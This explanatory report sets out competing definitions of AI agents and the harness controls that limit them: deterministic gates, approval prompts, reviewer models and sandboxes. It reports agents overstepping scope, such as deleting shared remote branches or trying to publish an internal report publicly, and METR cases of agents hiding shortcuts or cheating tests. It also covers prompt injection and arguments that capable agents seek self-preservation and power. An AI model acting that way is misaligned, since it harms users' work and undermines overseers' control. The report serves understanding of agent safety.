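# What counts as an AI agent, and how guardrails and human approval limit what it does

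## How a language model is turned into an agent

Most software engineers now use "AI agent" to mean a language model that calls tools in a loop until a task is done. The tools are ordinary programs, such as a web search, a command line or a payment service. Organisations already use agents to process documents, answer customers and write production code, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues describe in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), which the Australian government funded.

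Researchers and companies disagree about what else a system needs to count as an agent. They also disagree about how to limit what an agent does, since one that can delete files and send data could choose the wrong files or the wrong destination. Some favour fixed rules in ordinary code, some want a person to approve important actions, and some have a second model approve them. All of these limits apply to the loop that connects the model to its tools.

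### One turn of the loop

On its own, a large language model only turns text into more text. It can write a command to delete a file, but it cannot run the command. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) therefore holds that a model becomes an agent only inside software that supplies, at minimum, a memory to carry state from one call to the next and tools to act with. Engineers call this software the harness. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses for programming. Both alternate the model's reasoning with actions, a cycle that goes back to a method called ReAct.

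A turn begins when the harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model will read. In Codex, this includes general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it should ask permission, the current folder, and finally the user's request (Bolin, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, 2026). The description of the shell tool, for example, contains the tool's name, a line explaining that it runs a command and returns the output, and fields for the command, the folder and a time limit.

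The model then generates a reply. If the reply is an ordinary message, the turn is over. If the reply contains a tool call, which is a structured block with a tool's name and the arguments to pass to it, the harness parses the block, runs the tool and adds the output to the context. Then it sends the whole context to the model again. In outline:

```
context = tool descriptions + the user's goal
repeat:
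    reply = model(context)
    add reply to context
    if reply contains no tool call: show reply to the user and stop
    for each tool call in reply:
        if the checks allow the call: result = run(call)
        else: result = "refused"
        add result to context
```

Every request and result stays in the context, so the conversation also serves as short-term memory, a point Willison makes in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025). A model can read only a limited amount of text in one call, and an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a turn, so Codex replaces a conversation with a shorter version once it passes a set length. Claude Code also compacts long conversations, and Anthropic warns in its documentation that an instruction such as "don't push" can get lost when that happens.

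The loop normally ends when the model replies without calling a tool. It can also end because the reply hit a length limit or the model refused to continue, according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The basic loop doesn't test whether the task succeeded. The last message may be a report that the job is finished or a question for the user.

### The model requests and the harness acts

Anthropic tells developers in the same guide that "the model never runs anything on its own." It emits a request, which other software carries out. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, likewise describes a model that proposes the next step and a harness that determines what the model sees, what it can do and how the system catches errors.

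This division makes guardrails possible because ordinary software receives a complete description of each action before performing it. The checks in the seventh line of the outline run at that point, and they can refuse the call however the model has justified it. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, instructions in a prompt, or in a rules file such as CLAUDE.md, affect what the model tries to do but do not change what the harness allows.

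The check covers only the call itself, though, and one call can do a great deal. For example, a short command can run a long script. The developer also doesn't always control the point where the check would run. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search, on its own servers, where the model may search several times before the developer's program receives anything. For those tools, the developer mostly just chooses whether to switch them on.

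### One request, traced

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several cases from the company's internal log of misbehavior by its agents. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match some of them and issued a delete command.

Branches belong to Git, the system that most programmers use to keep track of versions of their code. A branch is a named line of work. A developer has local branches on their own machine, and the team shares remote branches on a server. The user's four words specify neither which of these to clean up nor how old is old. In Git's terms, the run would go roughly like this:

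1. The harness sends the model the request, along with the description of a shell tool.
2. The model requests `git branch --remotes`. The harness runs the command and adds the list of names to the context.
3. The model picks out names that fit a pattern and requests `git push origin --delete`, followed by those names.
4. The harness runs the command. As Git's manual explains, this option deletes every listed branch from the remote repository.
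5. The model writes a message to report the result, and the loop ends.

Step 2 is harmless and step 4 may destroy a colleague's work, yet both are shell commands that pass through the same tool.

### Where a safeguard could sit

Before step 1, a developer can limit the available tools by having the harness leave some out of the descriptions, so that the model can't request them. *SkVM* (2026), a paper on moving agent instructions between harnesses, notes that some harnesses offer a rich set of file and search tools, while others offer only basic reading, writing and shell commands. If the agent in the example had been given a tool for listing branches but no shell, it could have completed step 2 but gone no further.

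A deterministic gate would sit between steps 3 and 4. It is ordinary code, with no model in it, that checks the proposed call against prewritten rules and always gives the same result for the same input. Here, a rule might block any command that begins with `git push` and contains `--delete`. A second gate could run on the server, outside the harness's control. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes rules that a team can set for its important branches, which by default prevent those branches from being deleted.

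An approval point is a place where the loop stops until a person accepts or rejects a proposed action or plan. In Claude Code, the person sees the command, a short description of it, and options including yes, no, and yes without asking again for similar commands. In the example, this prompt could appear after step 3, showing the delete command. It could also appear earlier, if the agent had to show which branches it planned to remove.

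After step 3, a second model could review proposed actions in place of a person. It returns a verdict to the harness, which then runs or refuses the call. Anthropic lists the branch deletion among the actions its reviewer should block, because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only local branches. This kind of review has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most Anthropic subscription plans since August 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

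A sandbox takes effect during step 4, while the command runs. It uses the operating system to restrict which files and network addresses a program can reach. The same limits apply to any other programs that the first one starts, so they cover the script that looked harmless as a single call. If the sandbox blocked access to the team's server, the delete command would run but fail. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes more specific controls for agents that run in the company's cloud. A separate service handles all their traffic with the code server and checks, for instance, that a push goes only to the branch set for that session. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox applies to its own shell tool, while tools that the user adds from outside must enforce their own limits. The sandbox would therefore not stop a delete made through an outside tool.

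After step 5, a person or a program reviews what the agent did. This review cannot prevent the action, but it can lead to a repair or a new rule. The reviewer mainly uses the trace, which Reid and colleagues define as the recorded sequence of an agent's inputs, intermediate reasoning, tool calls and observations. Here the trace would include the list of branches, the pattern and the delete command. Many programmers instead review an agent's work by looking at the changed lines in their files, but they would see nothing wrong here because the agent changed no file.

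A harness can combine several of these in a fixed order. According to Anthropic's documentation, when the automated reviewer is on, Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, then allows most read-only actions and edits inside the project, and sends nearly everything else to the reviewer. The listing in step 2 would normally run immediately. The delete would go to the reviewer unless the user had written a rule to refuse such commands or send them to a person.

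### Four causes of harmful actions

The same delete command could have different causes. Anthropic designed its reviewer to guard against four: overeager initiative, honest mistakes, prompt injection, and a model pursuing a goal of its own. These names describe patterns of behaviour. Reid and colleagues similarly caution that saying an agent "plans" means that it produces outputs people would associate with planning in a human, and implies nothing about human-like understanding or intent.

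Overeager initiative means that the agent works towards the user's goal but goes beyond what the user would approve. In the example, it would remove shared branches because a shorter list looks tidier. In another case, from Anthropic's announcement of August 2026, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the reviewer blocked the attempt. Such actions are hard to catch because they look like sensible problem-solving. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tests for this behaviour on harmless tasks and counts it as separate from the better-known failure in which a system exploits a flaw in how its designers score it. The agents overstep a clear limit on their authority even when there is no score to exploit.

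An honest mistake is an error about what an action will affect. For example, the agent might mistake remote branches for the user's private copies. In September 2026, a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, as Fadilpašić reported in *'I broke something'* (2026). SC Media UK's headline gives the cause: *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. A junction is a folder entry that points to another folder, so a deletion that follows one can reach files outside the folder where it started.

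In a prompt injection, somebody plants instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page, a file or a tool's output, and the text enters the context alongside the user's request. For example, a file in the repository might tell any AI agent to delete certain branches. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) classes this as an environment-side failure, and classes misread goals and actions outside the agent's scope as agent-side failures. The paper also attributes some failures to mandates that are too broad, such as "resolve all complaints", and "clean up old branches" is somewhat too broad in the same way. It treats people who deploy an agent to do harm as a separate problem, which Anthropic's four causes leave out.

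These categories are easier to define than to apply. Anthropic attributes the branch deletion to "a misinterpreted instruction", which sounds like an honest mistake, but classifies it as overeagerness in the next sentence. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) tries to separate mistakes from other unintended harm using the reasoning the model wrote before acting. The test is whether the harmful step was an intended goal or a mistake made while pursuing a harmless one. The distinction matters because more capable models should make fewer mistakes, but the other kind of harm may remain however capable they become. A guardrail that checks only the action doesn't need this distinction, because it would block the same command whether or not the harm was a mistake.

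The fourth cause, a model with a goal of its own, is the most disputed. In the example, the agent might delete a branch because it contained code for monitoring agents. Anthropic wrote in its account of the reviewer that it did not currently see this in practice. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by an organisation that evaluates AI models, complicates that statement by listing 44 incidents in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, 21 of them from Anthropic's published reports on its models. In 25 of the 44, the agent both went beyond its scope and took some step to hide what it had done.

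However, hiding a shortcut is different from having a separate aim, and in many of METR's cases the agent was trying to cheat on a test it had been told to pass. The catalogue is also a selection of interesting cases, so it doesn't show how often such incidents happen. It is still relevant to review afterwards, because in none of the 44 cases did an agent effectively disable a monitor or erase the evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all, but says it relies mostly on public reports and cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

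## Defining an agent by how it is built

Many engineers define an agent as any system whose software is arranged to run the loop described above, regardless of how capable the model is or what its maker promises.

Willison, a software developer who collects definitions of "agent", put this view into one sentence in September 2025: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." (LLM stands for large language model.) He had long been reluctant to use the word because everyone seemed to mean something different by it. When he asked for definitions on Twitter, he got 211, which he had a model sort into 13 groups. The word was already hard to define in 1994, when an article by Michael Wooldridge, which Willison quotes, reported Carl Hewitt's remark that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses researchers on agents just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses mainstream AI.

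Willison includes tools and a loop because they match how model companies have already designed their interfaces, and a goal because the loop has to end somewhere. The goal here is only a task with a stopping condition, whereas other definitions rely on goals in a fuller sense. Willison considered adding that a user sets the goal, but left it out because one model can set a goal for another, as Claude Code can when it hands part of a job to a sub-agent.

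Willison explained in *What is agentic engineering?* (March 2026) that the agent is the software around the model. The same model can therefore be part of an agent in one program and a plain text generator in another.

### What anyone can check

The best argument for this definition is that someone with the source code can check whether a system fits it without taking a view on intelligence or intention. They can see whether the program calls a language model, runs the tools the model requests, sends the results back to the model, and can start another round based on the model's reply.

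Looser definitions lead to arguments that are partly about what "agent" means. In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said that agents were about a decade away, one day after Willison accepted 2025 as the year of agents. Willison's collection *19 posts tagged "agent-definitions"* explains that Karpathy meant something "like an employee or an intern", which would have to remember what people told it and keep learning, while Willison meant coding tools that people were already using.

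Researchers have found the structural definition useful for the same reason. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, adopt Willison's sentence word for word because it covers many kinds of system and is still precise about how they run. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes an agent in almost the same way. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, from the research organisation GovAI, scores an agent's autonomy from the code that runs it. Scoring the agent without running it saves money and avoids the risk of letting it act.

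However, checking whether a program fits such a definition requires reading its code. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tried to find agents that employees run on company computers without approval. They define an agent much as Willison does, as software that reaches a language model, runs a loop to turn the model's output into actions, and has tools to act with. From outside, though, such a program looks like any other that holds a connection open and runs commands.

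To show this, they built "behavioural twins" of agents, the same programs connected to a service with no AI in it. Two detection rules that looked only at behaviour flagged every twin as an agent. The researchers' own detector, which also identifies the service at the other end of the connection, flagged no twins and found every agent in most runs. They tested only 12 artificial agents on one workstation, so the detector may do worse elsewhere. The problem with relying on behaviour is more general, because the model is usually on somebody else's server and the pattern of commands alone doesn't reveal it.

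### From ReAct to tool calling

The idea of the loop came before people agreed on what "agent" means. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave Google's PaLM model a few worked examples in which thoughts, actions and observations alternate. For factual questions, the model could take three actions: search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on it, or finish with an answer.

The model could decide when to finish, but the researchers cut it off after seven steps on one set of questions and five on another, having found that more steps didn't help. It often got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. When checking facts, the model was right 60.9% of the time with tools and 56.3% when it reasoned without them. On questions that required several facts, it did slightly worse with tools, at 27.4% against 29.4%.

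Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) write in *ASTELD* that AutoGPT, released in March 2023, was the first program of this kind to go viral. By that November, the developer Josh Bickett was joking about the definition in a cartoon where a simpleton and a sage both call an agent "An LLM in a loop with an objective", while the anxious person between them draws a complicated flowchart.

Model companies later built tool calling into their interfaces, so a basic agent takes very little code. OpenAI's *Building agents* now teaches tool calling to beginners.

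### Workflows, tools and independence

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024) distinguishes agents from workflows. In a workflow, models may carry out the steps, but code written in advance sets their order. In an agent, the model chooses what to do next and which tools to use. For example, a program that always writes an advertisement and then translates it is a workflow.

Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, where they are more predictable, and agents for tasks where the number of steps can't be known in advance. It also suggests using neither when a single model call is enough. The same article describes agents as models "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". Hannah Moran of Anthropic shortened this to "models using tools in a loop" at a conference in May 2025.

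In a talk two weeks later, the software engineer Solomon Hykes gave a ruder definition, "an LLM wrecking its environment in a loop," which Willison (2025) called the best he had seen yet. Hykes's diagram shows actions going from the model to the environment and feedback coming back. A dotted arrow connects a person to the model, and another leads to a box marked "Stop". Hykes was joking, but some tools do delete things, a risk that the harmless-sounding phrase "using tools" doesn't convey.

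*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026), a study of how people use agents, defines an agent more broadly, as an AI system equipped with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. The definition does not require a loop because Anthropic could not have identified loops in the requests that customers' programs send to its models. It has no reliable way to tell which requests belong to the same session, so it analysed 998,481 individual tool calls instead.

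OpenAI has tended to stress independence instead. When it launched a browser-controlling agent called Operator in January 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, defined agents as systems that "can do work for you independently". OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* uses nearly the same wording. So did a press pack of October 2025, which led Willison to complain that OpenAI was adding to the confusion over the term. At its launch, Operator often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, and the definition gives no way to tell how many such requests would make its work no longer independent.

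Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, an e-book for businesses, also vaguely describes agents as working independently. OpenAI's practical guide goes on to describe the same kind of loop, and the two companies mostly agree about how agents are built. The word "independently" describes what agents are for, in terms meant for customers.

### Five systems

Some ordinary systems count as agents under some definitions but not others. The table applies the definitions above and two more. Li and colleagues require a language model that keeps information from one interaction to the next, makes multi-step plans, uses tools, and can act without a person approving each step. At the other extreme, a textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, which Willison also quotes, counts anything that acts in an environment as an agent, including worms, thermostats and countries.

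| System | Willison; Anthropic, 2024 | Anthropic, 2026 | OpenAI | Li and colleagues | Poole and Mackworth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with web search | Yes, if it can search again after reading the results | Yes | Unclear | Usually not | Probably |
| Fixed chain of model calls | No | Only if it has tools | No | No | Probably |
| Coding agent that asks before each command | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes |
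| The same agent running unattended | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it keeps information between sessions | Yes |
| Thermostat | No | No | No | No | Yes |

OpenAI's guide does not make clear whether a chatbot that can search the web is an agent. It excludes "simple chatbots" but includes a code example called "Search agent", which can search the web and save the results. *Building agents* is also unclear. It excludes a chatbot that answers questions and includes one that is connected to other systems and takes action, so the answer depends on whether a search counts as an action.

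The fixed chain fails most of the tests because none of its models chooses the next step, however many it contains. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026), however, uses "agent" for any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools, so every link in the chain would count as one.

A thermostat has everything in Willison's definition except the language model. It reads the temperature, switches the heating on or off, and reads the temperature again, all to reach a target. Reid and colleagues limit their report to agents with language models, but they count rule-based automation as another form of AI agent because it also has a loop. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines agents as systems that act, observe the effect and use the feedback to adapt how they act. That definition doesn't mention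 language models, but a thermostat whose rule never changes would probably still fail it.

Requiring a language model is reasonable when the subject is guardrails, because a language model can misread an instruction like "clean up old branches" or obey a sentence hidden in a web page. A thermostat can break, but it can't fail in either of these ways.

The two coding agents are the most important case because they are the same program with different settings. In Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026, new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Under Li and colleagues' definition, these users changed whether the program was an agent each time they changed the setting.

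The stricter definition is useful in one way, because it gives a name to software that acts while nobody is watching, which is more dangerous than software that waits for permission. But it makes comparing ways to limit agents awkward, because a system that needs approval no longer counts as an agent. Under Willison's definition, approval is one possible limit on an agent, and people can ask how well it works.

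### Chatbots, memory and the missing line

One complaint about the structural definition is that it is too broad, since most people wouldn't call a chatbot an agent just because it can run a few searches. Defenders of the definition can accept that such a chatbot is an agent, because it chooses its own steps as it searches, reads and searches again, and the text it reads from strangers could contain a prompt injection. It has fewer ways to do harm than a coding agent because its tools are weaker, which is clear from the list of tools.

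A drawback of this definition is that the word "agent" alone conveys little about how much a system does. Boris Mann, another writer in Willison's collection, remarked in May 2026 that "11 AI agents" means about as much as 11 spreadsheets or 11 browser tabs. Commenting on Anthropic's article, however, Willison wrote that using "agent" for any model with tools had never felt right to him. Anthropic's own 2026 definition comes close to doing that.

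A second complaint is that memory doesn't need to be listed as a separate part of an agent. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* lists it alongside the model, the tools and feedback from the environment. Willison replies that the conversation already serves as short-term memory, and that a developer can add long-term memory as another set of tools.

This answers Raschka well enough, but Li and colleagues ask for information that lasts between interactions, which a single conversation doesn't provide. Still, it would be odd to require lasting memory, because an agent without it can delete a colleague's branches as thoroughly as an agent with it. The definition also leaves out responsibility, which Willison thinks only human staff can have. Responsibility matters more for deciding who should approve an action than for defining an agent.

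The hardest objection to Anthropic's distinction between workflows and agents is that there may be no line between them. Pocock, in *Anthropic thinks you should build agents like this*, wrote that the difference "still feels to me like a gradient". Anthropic's own examples support him, because in two of the patterns it calls workflows, a model makes some of the decisions about what happens next. In one, a central model divides a task into subtasks that nobody defined beforehand and hands them to other models. In the other, one model keeps revising a text while a second criticises it and decides whether another round is needed.

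Workflows can also contain agents. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* describes stages that run in a fixed order, each of which is an agent that makes decisions and calls tools. *Workflow vs. Agent* notes that many real systems mix scripted steps with steps that a model chooses.

The definition still works if people apply it to individual decisions rather than whole products. For each step, the code shows whether a fixed rule or the model's output selected it. A bank's system might always check a customer's identity first, then let a model investigate the complaint with whichever tools it selects, and always end by sending the proposed refund to a clerk. The middle part is an agent, because the bank can't list its actions in advance, so it makes little sense to argue about whether the whole system is one. The model's freedom in that part is a matter of degree, which scales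 of autonomy try to measure.

### Limits that are already in the loop

Willison wrote that he now assumes a developer who mentions an agent means a model with tools in a "bounded loop". A structural definition so includes a little bounded autonomy, this report's term for the freedom to choose actions within limits that others have set. The limits here are the set of tools and the stopping condition, and both can be very weak.

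The set of tools limits what the model can affect. The model in ReAct could search Wikipedia and answer, so the worst it could do was give a wrong answer. Most coding agents have a shell, which can run almost any command. Some agents can also add to their tools. Pirch and colleagues studied agents in the style of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that people run on their own computers. These agents can install add-ons made by strangers or modify their own code, so their original tools don't limit them much unless something outside them controls what they may install.

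The stopping condition has a similar weakness, because it often depends on the model's output. In the basic loop, the program continues for as long as the model outputs tool calls. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, point out that this kind of exit does not guarantee that the loop will end. In their example, the open-source project Bisheng called the model again after each web search request. The conversation grew with every round, and the code did not limit the number of calls or the time.

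Hou and colleagues wrote a scanner to look for such loops in 6,549 repositories of agent code. It flagged 74 loops, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them by hand, in 47 projects. Those projects are under 1% of the repositories, but the scanner can find only loops that are visible in the source code and cannot detect when an agent will keep working without making progress.

A simple remedy, already available to most developers, is to limit the number of turns. Popular toolkits for building agents, including OpenAI's, let a developer set a maximum, after which the harness stops the loop whatever the model outputs. Hou and colleagues found that developers sometimes leave out the limit, set it badly or put it in a part of the program that doesn't cover the repetition.

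Some of OpenAI's definitions of an agent include limits on what it does. *Building agents* defines an agent as having instructions, tools and guardrails, and *A business leader's guide to working with agents* says it operates "within guardrails set by humans". Taken literally, these definitions exclude a program with shell access and no restrictions, even though such a program needs guardrails most. OpenAI also counts a sentence in the prompt as a guardrail, although the model may not follow it.

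Even a firm limit on turns mainly prevents waste, such as an agent searching all night at its owner's expense. No reasonable limit would have stopped the agent that deleted the remote branches, because the deletion took only two commands.

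## Defining an agent by the goals it pursues

Many researchers in AI theory and philosophy take agency to mean steering events towards an outcome. Their definitions depend much more on the goal than on how the software is arranged, so they would not call a program an agent if it ran tools in a loop without making progress towards one.

Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, distinguished a weak notion of agency from a strong one. In the weak sense, an agent operates without direct human intervention, communicates with other agents or people, responds promptly to changes around it, and takes the initiative to pursue goals. In the strong sense, its designers also describe or build it using concepts normally applied to humans, such as belief, intention and obligation. Today's coding agents fit the weak notion fairly well, at least when nobody is approving each command.

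Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, sought a definition that would exclude ordinary programs. They define an autonomous agent as a system that senses its environment and acts on it over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda", in ways that affect what it senses later. A payroll program fails because its output doesn't normally change what it reads next, and because it runs once and then stops until someone starts it again. A spell checker that corrects text as someone types might pass. The agenda can come from a designer, so a thermostat also passes, which Franklin and Graesser accept as an extreme case.

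Thirty years later, *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) still found no standard definition. It treats goal-directed behaviour as one of five dimensions on which a system can be more or less like an agent. The others are interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, and consistency over time.

### Explaining a system by what it wants

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways people predict what a system will do. They can work from its physical properties (the physical stance), from what its makers built it to do (the design stance), or from the assumption that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them (the intentional stance). A programmer who complains that "the agent deleted my branch because it thought nobody was using it" is taking the intentional stance. That explanation may be useful whether or not the model literally thought anything.

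The problem with the intentional stance is that it can be applied to almost anything. Wooldridge and Jennings borrow an example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, in which a light switch is a very cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes we want it to. This description fits everything the switch does, but it is pointless because we understand switches well enough to explain them more simply.

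Wooldridge and Jennings conclude that an agent is a system that people can describe most simply by taking the intentional stance, which means attributing beliefs and desires to it. Whether a system counts as an agent then depends partly on the observer, since an engineer who understands a machine has less need to mention its beliefs. Language models fit this definition well even for their developers, who can have every number in a model's network and still find it far easier to predict its next command from the task it is working on.

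### Testing whether behaviour depends on its effects

*Discovering Agents* (2022), by Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule by which it picks its actions, if its actions had different effects on the world. The paper uses the example of a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe to show that what a system does is not enough to tell whether it is an agent. Nobody thinks the rock is trying to stop the water, and it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit, however, would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

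They illustrate the definition with a mouse that stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse gets where it is heading 75% of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%. Going right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and going left gets it 30% of the time. An experimenter could test the mouse as follows:

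1. Move the cheese, so that it is usually on the left, and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse is an agent that wants cheese, it will start going left. It should also switch if the cheese stays put but the ice makes it slip 75% of the time.
2. Cut the connection between the mouse's choice and where it ends up, for instance by carrying it to a random square. Moving the cheese should now make no difference to its choice. If the choice still changes, something other than its consequences is driving it.
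3. Restore that connection, but make the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets cheese. If it stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese.

The researchers prove that a procedure based on such experiments correctly identifies which parts of a system are decisions and which are goals. The proof assumes, among other things, that every agent always makes the best choice for its goal and that the experimenter can change each part of the agent's world separately. Real systems don't meet these conditions, so in practice the test gives evidence but not proof.

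A thermostat fails the test, although it passes Franklin and Graesser's. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its designers together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to systems that learn by trial and error. The policy is usually fixed once training ends, so the agent is the training process.

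### A language model with and without a loop

*Discovering Agents* came out a few months before ChatGPT and does not discuss language models, but its test can be applied to one. Suppose a company changes its code server so that the usual delete command only archives a branch, and deleting one takes a different command. A user asks a model that is not running in a loop for a command to delete a branch. The model returns the old command and, like the thermostat, will keep doing the same thing until somebody retrains it or tells it about the change.

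However, adding a sentence about the new server to the prompt would probably make the model return the right command. Kenton and colleagues point out that people are easy to test because one can describe a change to them in ordinary language, and the same is true of a language model. Whether this makes the model an agent depends on how strictly one reads the definition. The added sentence changes the model's input, but not its weights (the numbers set during training) or the rule that turns prompts into replies.

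A loop makes the case for agency stronger, even under a definition based on goals, because it lets the system find out what its actions do. After running the old command, the model could list the branches, find the branch in the archive, look up the new command and try again, without anyone telling it about the change. But a loop isn't sufficient, since a script that retries the same failed command a hundred times also runs in a loop and would fail the test.

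The second step of the test is harder to apply. The model might switch commands because of what the commands do, or because programmers in its training data usually responded to similar error messages with a different command. The two explanations predict the same behaviour in familiar situations and differ only in unusual ones.

### Agency relative to a frame

The answers above depended on what one included in the system and what one counted as a change in its policy. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this dependence is unavoidable. They start from four conditions for agency. A system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that an observer has to make a choice before judging whether a system meets each condition, and they call the set of choices a reference frame.

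Someone has to decide where the system ends, for example. The physicist Niels Bohr described a person holding a stick, which may be part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. Likewise, the agent that deleted the branches could be the model alone or the model together with its harness. Someone also has to decide what counts as adaptation. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change. Whether the language model without a loop is adaptive depends on the same choice.

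Goals are the hardest property to identify, because behaviour alone doesn't show what a system's goal is. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° behaves exactly as if its goal were 20°, and one could say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. Mathematically, a reward that is always zero is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good.

Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof for later. Their claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary seems too strong, because they also suggest choosing the frame that best predicts or explains the system, and some frames will do this much better than others. For example, to predict the next tool call, an engineer needs a frame that includes the model, the text in its context and any memory it can read, because all of them affect the call.

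### Why a goal changes what a limit does

Alignment theory, which studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, is concerned with goals because they affect how a system reacts to restrictions. A guardrail changes what the system's actions do, so a command that used to delete a branch now returns a refusal. Kenton defines an agent as a system that changes its behaviour when its actions have different effects. An agent may therefore respond to the refusal by looking for another way to reach its goal, whereas a tool would stop.

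Users often want an agent to look for another way when its first attempt fails, as when it finds a broken link and looks for a working copy. But the agent that could not upload a report to an internal drive did the same thing when it tried to publish the report on a public site. Some alignment theorists therefore want agents to treat a person's objection as information about the goal, so that they defer to that person.

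*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a sufficiently capable agent is likely to seek self-preservation and power whatever goal it starts with, because both help with almost any goal. Giving it a harmless goal may not help. People may specify the goal badly, so that the system follows the letter of an instruction but not its spirit, or the system may learn a goal that produces the right behaviour in training and the wrong behaviour later.

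These arguments apply best to systems with broad knowledge and long plans. A coding agent that stops after one task gains little from preserving itself, and Bengio and colleagues list a short planning horizon and a narrow scope of action among the ways to reduce the danger. How strongly a system pursues its goal also matters. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) observes that many ethical principles depend on pursuing a goal only partially. For example, it is good to make money, but not by fraud.

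### The dispute over tools and agents

If goals are the problem, one solution is to build AI without them. Karnofsky (2012) proposed this, under the name "tool" AI, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of an early organisation concerned with AI risk. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The user can take that route or ignore it, and the program has no goal that tricking the user would serve.

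According to Karnofsky, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would do best on some measure. The tool then shows the result to a person, while the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky argued that in nearly all software, programmers can separate calculating an action from carrying it out, and so can choose which kind of system to build. This is also true of today's coding agents, since a harness can display a command without running it.

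The writer Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will displace tools anyway. One reason is economic. People would rather be driven somewhere than given good directions, and keeping a person in the process holds the system back more as the machine improves. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, no improvement to the algorithm can make the system more than twice as fast. In chess played by teams of people and programs, the people contributed a lot at first, but from around 2007 teams increasingly lost because of human errors, including misclicks.

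Gwern's other reason is that agents will be more intelligent. A system that can act can choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a problem. Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent can do at least as well as a tool, since it can always choose to only answer questions.

The economic argument has held up well. Companies now compete to sell agents, and users of Claude Code let it run without approval more often as they gain experience. The proof is weaker because, as Gwern notes, it assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. It also compares only performance, whereas Karnofsky's main claim was that tools are safer.

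Tools can also cause harm. Google Maps doesn't control traffic lights, but it changes traffic because so many drivers follow its directions, and Gwern mentions complaints from Los Angeles that such apps make traffic worse. By the test with the mouse, this effect wouldn't make Google Maps an agent unless it chose directions because of how they affect traffic.

Eric Drexler took a middle position in his 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*. He expected that advanced AI could consist of many separate services, each performing a limited task with limited resources and time. Together, these services could do whatever a single general agent could, including develop new services, without any of them having a long-term goal. This is close to bounded autonomy as engineers practise it, since most companies would rather buy a service that fixes bugs than one that pursues the company's success.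 The limits must still hold when people connect the services, though, because a model that calls other services in a loop can work towards a goal that none of them has alone.

Bengio and colleagues propose training AI in a way that doesn't give it goals. Their "Scientist AI" would have a model that generates theories to explain what it observes and a second part that answers questions with probabilities. It would learn only to explain and predict, whereas most chatbots learn to imitate or please people. To keep its forecasts from becoming self-fulfilling, it could answer as if it did not exist or had no effect on the world. Its developers would be designing it not to count as an agent under Kenton's definition, since its answers should stay the same even if their effects changed.

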